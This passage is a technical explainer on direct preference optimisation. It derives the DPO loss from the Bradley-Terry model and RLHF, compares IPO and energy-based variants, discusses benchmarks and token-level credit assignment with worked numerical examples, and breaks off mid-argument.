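# Direct preference optimisation, the response-level Bradley-Terry assumption and its autoregressive reformulation

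## Preference comparisons and text written token by token

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a large language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking the better response. Training raises the model's probability of producing the better response relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way of training on such comparisons.

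Both methods usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice, and apply it to complete responses. But a language model writes a response one token at a time. Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026) start from this mismatch in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* and propose a variant that compares the two responses at every step.

### Preference pairs and their labels

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, one preferred over the other. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual terms "chosen" for the preferred response, written here as $y^w$, and "rejected" for the other, $y^l$.

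*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) includes a problem in which Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The task is to find how many cookies each person gets. Suppose a model answers twice. Both answers correctly calculate 8 dozen, then 96 cookies, but the first divides 96 by 16 and gets 6, while the second gets 8. The first is labelled the chosen response and the second the rejected one. These labels apply to whole answers and don't show how much better the chosen one is or where the rejected one went wrong.

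A person can supply the label. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to help train OpenAI's InstructGPT models and had them rank 4 to 9 responses per prompt. Ranking is a quick way to collect comparisons, because 4 responses yield 6 pairs and 9 yield 36. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

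Other datasets get their labels from software. For their chatbot experiments, Oi and colleagues generated several responses to each prompt with the model itself, then used PairRM, a separate model that scores responses in pairs, to choose the preferred ones. A general-purpose language model can also label responses using a short written rubric. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4's judgments agreed with human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

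They also found biases in the judges. When they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases. When they padded 23 answers with reworded copies of their own list items, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. Those judges are long out of date, but if whatever supplies the labels favours length, the preference pairs will too.

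### The Bradley-Terry model

Since annotators disagree this often, a model of their preferences has to predict a probability, not a verdict. The statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published theirs in 1952. *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (2025) explains it through sport: each team has an ability, and the difference between two abilities gives the logarithm of the odds that one team beats the other. For language models the competitors are responses, and the ability is a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that the chosen response wins is then

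$$P(y^w \succ y^l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^w)}}{e^{r(x,y^w)} + e^{r(x,y^l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any gap between rewards into a number between 0 and 1. If the chosen response has a reward of 3 and the rejected one a reward of 2, the gap is 1 and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that an annotator will pick the chosen response 73 times in 100. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of −1 gives 0.27.

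The preference probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 103 and 102 give the same 0.73 as any other pair that differs by 1, so comparison data cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, call the reward "scale-free" for this reason, but the term is not quite right, because doubling both rewards doubles the difference and raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.88.

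The reward gap in real comparisons can be estimated from how often annotators agree. If two annotators choose independently, and each picks the better response with probability $p$, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. The InstructGPT contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, which gives a $p$ of about 0.84, or a reward gap of about 1.6. This estimate is rough because it treats every pair as equally hard, but it suggests that the outcome of a typical comparison is far from certain.

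The Bradley-Terry model also implies that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A must tend to beat C, because the differences in reward add up. Raheja and Pochhi point out that human preferences can form cycles, since different qualities may decide different comparisons. They also note that annotators differ, so one reward function may not describe them all. DPO and its autoregressive variant inherit these problems.

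### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF has three steps, and the InstructGPT work is the standard example of them.

1. Supervised fine-tuning. Contractors write good responses to a set of prompts (the training set had about 13,000 prompts), and the developers train the language model to imitate them.
2. Reward model. The developers take the fine-tuned model and replace its output layer, so that it returns one number for a prompt and a response. They then fit this number to the comparisons by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l))$, averaged over the pairs. This is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the observed label. It comes to 0.31 when the reward model places the chosen response 1 ahead, and to 1.31 when it places it 1 behind.
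3. Policy optimisation. The language model now in training, which the literature calls the policy, writes responses to prompts, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy so that the scores go up.

The third step needs a brake. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the policy $\pi$ pays a penalty for drifting away from it:

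$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's responses. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of the log-ratio $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over responses sampled from the policy, and it is zero when the policy and the reference model agree. The positive constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalises divergence from the reference model.

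A toy case shows the trade-off between reward and the penalty for departing from the reference model. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, the reference model gives them equal probability, and $\beta$ is 1. A policy that matches the reference has an expected reward of 0.5 and no penalty. A policy that always writes the better response has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.69, leaving 0.31. A policy that writes the better response 70% of the time has an expected reward of 0.70 and a penalty of 0.08, leaving 0.62, more than either extreme. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is a tenth as large, and always writing the better response leaves 0.93.

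Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring responses. DPO keeps this objective but replaces the second and third steps with a single loss on the preference pairs, so it needs no separate reward model.

### How researchers measure the result

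Five benchmarks matter for comparing DPO with its autoregressive variant. The first two have correct answers, and the other three use a language model as judge.

- GSM8K measures how often a model reaches the right final answer on grade-school word problems of 2 to 8 steps; Cobbe and colleagues set aside about 1,000 of its 8,500 problems for testing.
- MATH500 measures the same accuracy on harder problems from mathematics competitions, in fields such as algebra, geometry and number theory.
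- AlpacaEval 2 measures how often the judge prefers a model's response to one by GPT-4 Turbo, over 805 instructions, and its length-controlled win rate estimates what that figure would be if both responses had the same length.
- Arena-Hard measures a similar win rate against a fixed baseline model on 500 difficult prompts, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected from the public voting site Chatbot Arena.
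- MT-Bench measures the quality of conversation as the judge's average rating, from 1 to 10, on 80 two-turn questions.

AlpacaEval 2 controls for length because response length strongly affects the plain win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or detailed and scored the results against its own ordinary responses. The plain win rate was 22.9% for the concise version and 64.3% for the detailed one. Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the instruction, then recomputes the win rate with the length term set to zero. This narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6% and raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

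MT-Bench is the least able of the three judged benchmarks to distinguish between models. Li and colleagues took 20 leading models from April 2024 and counted the pairs whose confidence intervals did not overlap. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the pairs and Arena-Hard 87.4%. Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard, so they had an interest in the outcome, but the difference is large. A lead of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench is weak evidence that one model is better.

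### Tokens, prefixes and the chain rule

A language model works with tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt and the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token, appends it and runs the calculation again, until it draws a special token that ends the response. The first $i$ tokens of a response form a prefix. With $y_i$ for the $i$-th token, $y_{<i}$ for the prefix before it and $T$ for the number of tokens, the probability of the whole response is

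$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} \pi(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x).$$

The chain rule of probability says that the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. If a four-token response has next-token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.25, its probability is 0.09. The rule holds for any distribution over sequences. A model is autoregressive when it computes these conditional probabilities directly, as current chatbots generally do.

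Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. The KL penalty in the RLHF objective therefore splits into per-token terms, and Ouyang and colleagues applied it at each token. The reward, however, arrives only once, when the policy emits the token that ends the response. For that reason, as *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) notes, developers fit the reward model on complete sequences only. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) raises the same difficulty about the Bradley-Terry model, which in its usual form describes whole responses and has no link to individual tokens.

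Preference labels compare whole responses because, as Oi and colleagues accept, nobody can realistically ask users to judge the next token of an unfinished response. With the two cookie answers, an annotator who had read only as far as "96 cookies" would have nothing to choose between. But because DPO has no separate reward model to fit, Oi and colleagues see a way to define the reward on prefixes while keeping the existing labels.

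A similar approach has worked in a related problem. Cobbe and colleagues trained two kinds of verifier, models that estimate whether a solution to a word problem is correct. One made its estimate only at the end of the solution and the other after every token, but both learned from the same label, whether the final answer was right. The token-by-token verifier learned more slowly at first but eventually performed better. This is only partly encouraging, because the verifiers trained on 100 sampled solutions per problem, enough to learn which beginnings tend to end well, whereas a preference pair contains only two responses and one judgement of which is better.

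The preference label applies to complete responses, but the model generates them token by token. DPO uses one Bradley-Terry comparison between the two complete responses. Autoregressive DPO uses one at each prefix and multiplies the resulting probabilities. Both can learn from the same labelled pairs, so the data alone cannot determine the level at which the preference model should be defined.

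## Deriving the DPO loss from the Bradley-Terry model

Rafailov and colleagues derive the DPO loss from the RLHF objective in four steps. Throughout, they treat a response $y$ as a single object with one probability and one reward, so the algebra does not depend on $y$ being made up of tokens.

### From the best policy to the loss

The derivation starts by finding the policy that maximises the RLHF objective for a known reward. Fix a prompt $x$ and divide the objective by $-\beta$, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

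$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right].$$

Subtracting $r/\beta$ has the same effect as multiplying the reference model's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. These products don't add up to 1 over all responses, so divide them by their sum, the partition function $Z(x)$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

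The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*] - \log Z(x)$. The partition function $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference model with each response's probability reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$.

In the earlier toy case, two responses had rewards 1 and 0, the reference model gave them equal probability, and $\beta$ was 1. Then $Z = 0.5e + 0.5 \approx 1.86$, and the optimal policy produces the better response with probability $0.5e/1.86 \approx 0.73$, so the policy that produced it 70% of the time was already close to optimal.

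This step assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses, although a real network can represent only some of them. It also assumes that the reference model gives every response a positive probability, since no reward can raise a probability of zero.

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ this way for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. DPO gets around the sum by using the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

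$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

This rearrangement needs no new assumption. In the toy case, the log-ratio is $\log(0.73/0.5) \approx 0.38$ for the better response and $-0.62$ for the other. Adding $\log Z \approx 0.62$ to each gives the original rewards of 1 and 0.

The assumption about people enters when Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. An annotator's choice now depends only on the difference between two rewards, each for a complete response. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels:

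$$P(y^w \succ y^l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y^w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y^l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l \mid x)}\right).$$

If the responses answered different prompts, the two partition functions would generally differ and the intractable sum would remain.

All that is left is to fit the model. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, and take the negative log-likelihood of the labels in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

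$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(d)\big], \qquad d = \beta\,\big[\ell(y^w) - \ell(y^l)\big], \qquad \ell(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is the log-ratio of a response, and $d$ is the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. This step assumes that the labels are independent draws from the Bradley-Terry probabilities and that the comparisons are varied enough to determine the policy.

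None of these assumptions involves tokens. Liu and colleagues write out the token-by-token factorisation in their background section, then derive the same loss without using it. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, go further and treat the problem as a bandit problem, in which each response is one action from a finite set. The argument also extends to rankings of several responses, where the partition function cancels in the same way.

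### Rewards that give the same preferences

The cancellation reflects a more general result. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ by a function of the prompt alone, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that equivalent rewards have the same preference probabilities, because $f(x)$ cancels in every reward difference, and the same optimal policy, because $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ multiplies both the numerator of $\pi^*$ and its partition function.

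DPO needs this result because its implicit reward, $\beta \log (\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, can't take arbitrary values. The policy's probabilities add up to 1, so the implicit reward's partition function must equal 1. In the toy case, rewards of 1 and 0 give $Z = 1.86$, but the equivalent rewards 0.38 and −0.62 give $Z = 1$. Rafailov and colleagues show that every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that meets this constraint, provided the reference model gives every response a positive probability. The restricted form can therefore still represent all Bradley-Terry preferences and all optimal policies.

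Because $f(x)$ can differ between prompts, implicit rewards can be compared only between responses to the same prompt. The theorem concerns only what the policy can represent, and it doesn't show that a finite set of comparisons will identify the right reward.

### The gradient and its single weight

For one preference pair with margin $d$, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-d)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^l \mid x)\big].$$

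Gradient descent moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-d)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the opposite label, so a pair gets more weight when the policy orders it wrongly. (The paper's appendix prints the sigmoid with its sign reversed, which would favour the pairs already in the right order. The main text has it right.)

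Take two four-token responses with $\beta = 1$. The log-ratios of the chosen response's tokens are 0.5, −0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, and those of the rejected response's tokens are 0.1, 0.6, −0.8 and 0.2. They add up to 1.5 and 0.1, so the margin is 1.4. The loss is $-\log \sigma(1.4) = 0.220$ and the weight is $\sigma(-1.4) = 0.198$. Other margins would give the following values:

| Margin | Probability of the observed label | Loss | Weight |
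|---|---|---|---|
| −1.4 | 0.198 | 1.620 | 0.802 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1.4 | 0.802 | 0.220 | 0.198 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Each preference pair has a single weight, regardless of how much each token contributes to the margin. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weight, the language model can degenerate and produce poor text.

### The experiments of 2023

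Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled test, GPT-2-large had to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the labels, so they could measure the true reward. Across 22 training runs, DPO reached a higher reward at every level of KL divergence than the other methods, including PPO with direct access to the classifier's scores.

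The second task was to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. In a direct comparison, human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. When the same models summarised news articles, which were not in their preference data, the win rates against human-written summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

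For dialogue, Rafailov et al. trained Pythia-2.8B on a dataset of 170,000 conversations from Anthropic. DPO did at least as well as sampling 128 responses and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. They used this sampling method as a substitute for PPO because they found no prompt or sampling temperature at which a publicly available PPO model beat the original Pythia-2.8B.

These results established DPO as a serious alternative to PPO but did not show that it was clearly better. The raters behind the 58% figure agreed only 65% of the time, and the win rates from GPT-4's judgements changed with the wording of its instructions.

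### Preferences that are nearly certain

The Bradley-Terry model can't produce a preference probability of exactly 1 from finite rewards. A probability of 0.9 requires a reward gap of about 2.2, 0.99 requires 4.6 and 0.999 requires 6.9. Azar and colleagues point out that if annotators always prefer one response, the reward gap becomes infinite and the optimal policy gives the other response a probability of zero for every value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty has no effect.

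Small samples often look unanimous, even though genuine unanimity may be rare. A pair with only one label always has an observed preference of 100%. If the true preference is 80%, three annotators will all pick the better response about half the time. As the table above shows, the training weight on a pair with unanimous labels shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so the loss for that pair alone has no minimum at any finite margin.

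Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the way DPO and RLHF value a preference probability. They write a general objective,

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}],$$

in which $\mu$ is the distribution that supplied the responses for comparison and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, $\Psi(q) = \log \frac{q}{1-q}$ gives the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO. This function has no upper limit. It values an increase from 0.982 to 0.993 as much as one from 0.50 to 0.73.

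Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets $\Psi(q) = q$, which can't exceed 1. They then derive a loss for preference pairs which, up to a constant factor, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^w,y^l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\left(\frac{d}{\beta} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

The factor of one half comes from counting each pair in both orders, with a target of $1/\beta$ for the observed order and 0 for the reverse. IPO's target margin is therefore 0.5 for every pair. The four-token example has a margin of 1.4, so DPO would raise it further, while IPO would lower it.

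If one of two responses always wins and the reference model gives them equal probability, IPO's optimal policy produces the winner 62% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 99% of the time when it is 0.1. DPO's optimal policy produces it every time for both values of $\beta$. Azar and colleagues saw the same contrast in simulations with three actions, but they tested only toy problems and left language models to future work.

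In one of their simulations, the preferences among four actions partly form a cycle. They report that at $\beta = 0.1$ DPO picks an action that beats one rival 99% of the time but loses to each of the other two 75% of the time. This is puzzling because, if every pair appears equally often, an exact Bradley-Terry fit ranks the actions by total wins. It would therefore favour the action that beats all three rivals 75% of the time, which is the one IPO picks.

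RLHF's reward model has the same infinite target, so the objection isn't specific to DPO. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model and never fit it perfectly. On this view, DPO's weakness comes from dropping the separate model. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) gives some support for this. It studies why DPO improves when developers repeat it in rounds, and attributes much of the gain to the explicit preference model that this procedure adds. Zhang's method trains such a model first, distils it into the policy, and performs about as well as iterative DPO with 42% less training time.

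Ordinary training also limits the damage. Developers stop after a few passes over the data. The policy also uses the same parameters for every pair, so it can't easily push the margins of similar pairs with conflicting labels in opposite directions. Overfitting is still a risk, though. In *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO for three passes and found that its MT-Bench score fell rapidly after the first.

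In the same experiments, however, IPO did worse than DPO, with a length-controlled win rate of 13.0% on AlpacaEval 2 against 17.4%. This comparison may be unfair to IPO, because Hong and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 0.01 for every method. That set IPO's target for the difference between the two log-ratios at 50, which is too large to restrain the difference much.

IPO also has problems. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises its uniform target because it amplifies the training signal from nearly tied pairs and dampens it for pairs with a clear winner. A policy can also reach the target without favouring the chosen response. If the reference model makes the rejected response 7.4 times as probable as the chosen one and $\beta$ is 1, a policy with zero IPO loss still makes it 4.5 times as probable. The IPO objective also compares the policy's responses with responses from $\mu$, so its optimum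 depends on $\mu$. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies this dependence in detail.

Azar and colleagues also prove that if the Bradley-Terry fit has a finite solution, the optimal DPO policy matches the optimal RLHF policy for the fitted reward, even when real preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Cyclic preferences therefore cast doubt on both methods and give no reason to prefer RLHF.

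### Several policies with the same loss

Hong and colleagues object that the DPO loss may have more than one minimiser. A policy matches the RLHF optimum only if its implicit reward equals the true reward up to a function of the prompt, and minimising the loss guarantees this only if the minimiser is unique.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with equal reference probabilities. The dataset compares only A and B, and A wins 73% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is lowest when A is 2.72 times as probable as B. Probabilities of 0.49, 0.18 and 0.33 for A, B and C meet this condition, and so do 0.0073, 0.0027 and 0.99. The second policy nearly always produces C, which no annotator has judged. Azar and colleagues give a similar example for IPO, so switching to IPO doesn't remove the problem.

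Whether DPO has a unique solution depends on the data. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) proves that the solution is unique if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the sampling distribution gives every response a positive probability. Without full coverage, there are many solutions, including some that give the sampled responses almost no probability. A language model normally gives every token some probability, so its samples cover every response in principle, but a real dataset may contain only two responses per prompt. The guarantee therefore holds only with unlimited data, which developers cannot collect.

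DPO probably stays reasonable in practice because training starts from the reference model, which gives C a probability of 0.33, and because the network generalises from the responses it has seen. The derivation covers neither of these factors, nor does it describe the path to the minimum. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum, and *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) adds that a lower loss doesn't guarantee a higher expected reward. PPO, in contrast, samples from the current policy and penalises drift on those samples, so it would penalise a policy that started to move towards C.

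Hong and colleagues offer some direct evidence that DPO misses the RLHF optimum. Responses to unrelated prompts should have very low rewards, but after DPO training their implicit rewards were not much lower than those of the rejected responses.

Their remedy is to model the probability that a response beats every other possible response:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

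A model of this kind is called energy-based. It exponentiates a score for each option and normalises the results to get probabilities, with the negative reward as the energy. The reward of every response appears in the normalising sum. Hong and colleagues prove under mild assumptions that the maximum-likelihood solution is unique and matches the RLHF optimum. Oi and colleagues also use an energy formulation, but keep the Bradley-Terry comparison.

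This sum cannot be computed, so the Energy Preference Alignment (EPA) loss approximates it by comparing the chosen response with the rejected one and with a few responses borrowed from other prompts. Without the borrowed responses, EPA reduces to DPO. In the four-token example, the chosen and rejected responses have implicit rewards of 1.5 and 0.1, and adding two borrowed responses with a reward of 0 raises the loss from 0.220 to 0.526. If both original rewards then rise by 1, DPO's loss stays the same but EPA's falls to 0.344. EPA thus constrains the level of the rewards as well as their difference, though it still scores each response as a whole.

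EPA beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2, with a length-controlled win rate of 19.2% against 17.4%, and on MT-Bench, with a score of 7.71 against 7.55, but it needs more memory and computation. The results don't follow the theory closely. More borrowed responses should improve the approximation, yet raising their number from two to six lowered EPA's win rate to 16.6%, below DPO's. Adding a constant margin to the DPO loss raised DPO's win rate to 22.3%, a larger gain than EPA had achieved by replacing the Bradley-Terry model. EPA with the same margin reached 23.0%.

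## How one comparison per response acts on individual tokens

Since the log-ratio of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, the DPO loss for one preference pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{i=1}^{T^w} \ell_i^w - \beta \sum_{i=1}^{T^l} \ell_i^l\Big), \qquad \ell_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)}.$$

Oi and colleagues pad the shorter response so that both sums have $T$ terms. The terms then pair up by position, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(d_1 + \dots + d_T)$, where $d_i$ is the margin at position $i$. In the four-token example, the margins are 0.4, −0.8, 1.7 and 0.1. Their sum is 1.4, and DPO applies the sigmoid once, to that sum.

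### The same weight for every token

With $d$ for the total margin, the gradient given earlier becomes

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-d) \Big[\sum_{i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i^w \mid y_{<i}^w, x) - \sum_{i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i^l \mid y_{<i}^l, x)\Big].$$

The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-d)$ is outside both sums, so it is the same for every token of both responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that DPO masks none of the intermediate tokens. In the four-token example, each token has a weight of 0.198, even though the policy already strongly favours the chosen response at the third position (a margin of 1.7) and favours the rejected one at the second (a margin of −0.8).

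A large margin at one position also weakens the update at every other position. If the third margin were 0, the total would be −0.3 and every token would have a weight of 0.574. If it were 5, the total would be 4.7 and the weight would drop to 0.009. The second position would then get almost no correction, even though its own margin had not changed.

Tokens can still differ in their effect on training. Suppose the two cookie answers are identical up to the final division. The shared tokens have the same prefixes in both answers, so their gradients cancel exactly. After the answers diverge, the gradients no longer cancel exactly. If the rejected answer ends with a friendly closing sentence, DPO pushes down each token of that sentence with the same weight as the wrong number.

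Equal weights also lead to unequal changes in probability. A language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability, so a token with a probability of 0.99 barely moves, while one with a probability of 0.2 moves a lot. The size of the update therefore depends on how predictable the token was, which may have nothing to do with why the annotator preferred the response.

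Some variants, such as *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), give each token its own weight. But DPO's exact derivation relies partly on weighting all tokens equally. With unequal weights, the sum of token log-ratios is generally no longer the log-ratio of two normalised distributions, so the derivation doesn't apply, as *GAW-PO* (2026) acknowledges.

### Prefixes as states, tokens as actions

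*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), published two years before Autoregressive DPO, showed that the same loss also follows from a token-level model. It describes text generation as a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice in reinforcement learning. The state $s_i$ is the prompt plus the response so far, the action is the next token $y_i$, and appending that token gives the next state. Each token can earn a reward $r(s_i, y_i)$, and the Bradley-Terry model compares the two responses' total rewards.

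The derivation needs the value of a state, $V(s)$, which is the most that a policy can expect to earn from that state onwards, after paying the KL penalty:

$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)\, e^{[r(s,v) + V(s,v)]/\beta}.$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary, $V(s,v)$ is the value of the state after appending $v$, and a finished response has a value of 0. The optimal policy reweights the reference model's next-token probabilities by the same exponentials, and $V(s)$ normalises them. Taking logarithms gives

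$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid s_i)} = r(s_i, y_i) + V(s_{i+1}) - V(s_i).$$

The right-hand side is a soft advantage. It is the token's own reward plus the change in prospects that the token brings about. When these terms are added up along a response, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and drops out. Only the value of the starting state remains:

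$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid s_i)} = \sum_{i=1}^{T} r(s_i, y_i) - V(s_1).$$

Both responses start from the same state, the prompt, so $V(s_1)$ cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, as the partition function did in the original derivation. This leaves the DPO loss.

A small example shows how this spreads credit over tokens. Suppose every response has two tokens, each either A or B, the reference model gives both equal probability at each step, and $\beta$ is 1. The response AA earns a reward of 2 when it is complete, and every other response earns 0. The value is 0.95 at the start, then 1.43 if the first token is A and 0 if it is B.

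| Response | Reward | Log-ratio of first token | Log-ratio of second token | Sum | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.05 | 0.711 |
| AB | 0 | 0.48 | −1.43 | −0.95 | 0.096 |
| BA | 0 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 | 0.096 |
| BB | 0 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 | 0.096 |

The sums for AA and BA differ by 2, as do the rewards for the two responses. The first A gets credit, although it receives no reward itself, because it keeps the rewarded response possible. The second token gets all the blame in AB, while the first gets it all in BA because nothing after an initial B can change the reward.

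Rafailov and colleagues also prove that this form can represent any token-level reward, up to an equivalence. Two rewards are equivalent if they differ by $\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)$, where $\Phi$ is a function of the state that is 0 for finished responses. These differences also cancel along a response, so equivalent rewards give the same preferences and the same optimal policy. In the example, AA could earn 1.43 for its first token and 0.57 for its second, with AB losing 1.43 at its second token, and no comparison would reveal the difference. Preference data can therefore identify how good a prefix is for what follows, but not which token the reward arrives at.

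DPO therefore already has a consistent token-level interpretation, so the objection that it ignores tokens is too strong. Oi and colleagues reply that this analysis leaves the Bradley-Terry model unmodified. They are right, because the annotator still makes a single comparison between two totals.

### Assuming autoregression late costs nothing

Oi and colleagues have a second complaint, that DPO assumes an autoregressive policy only after deriving the objective.

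I think this matters less than it seems to.

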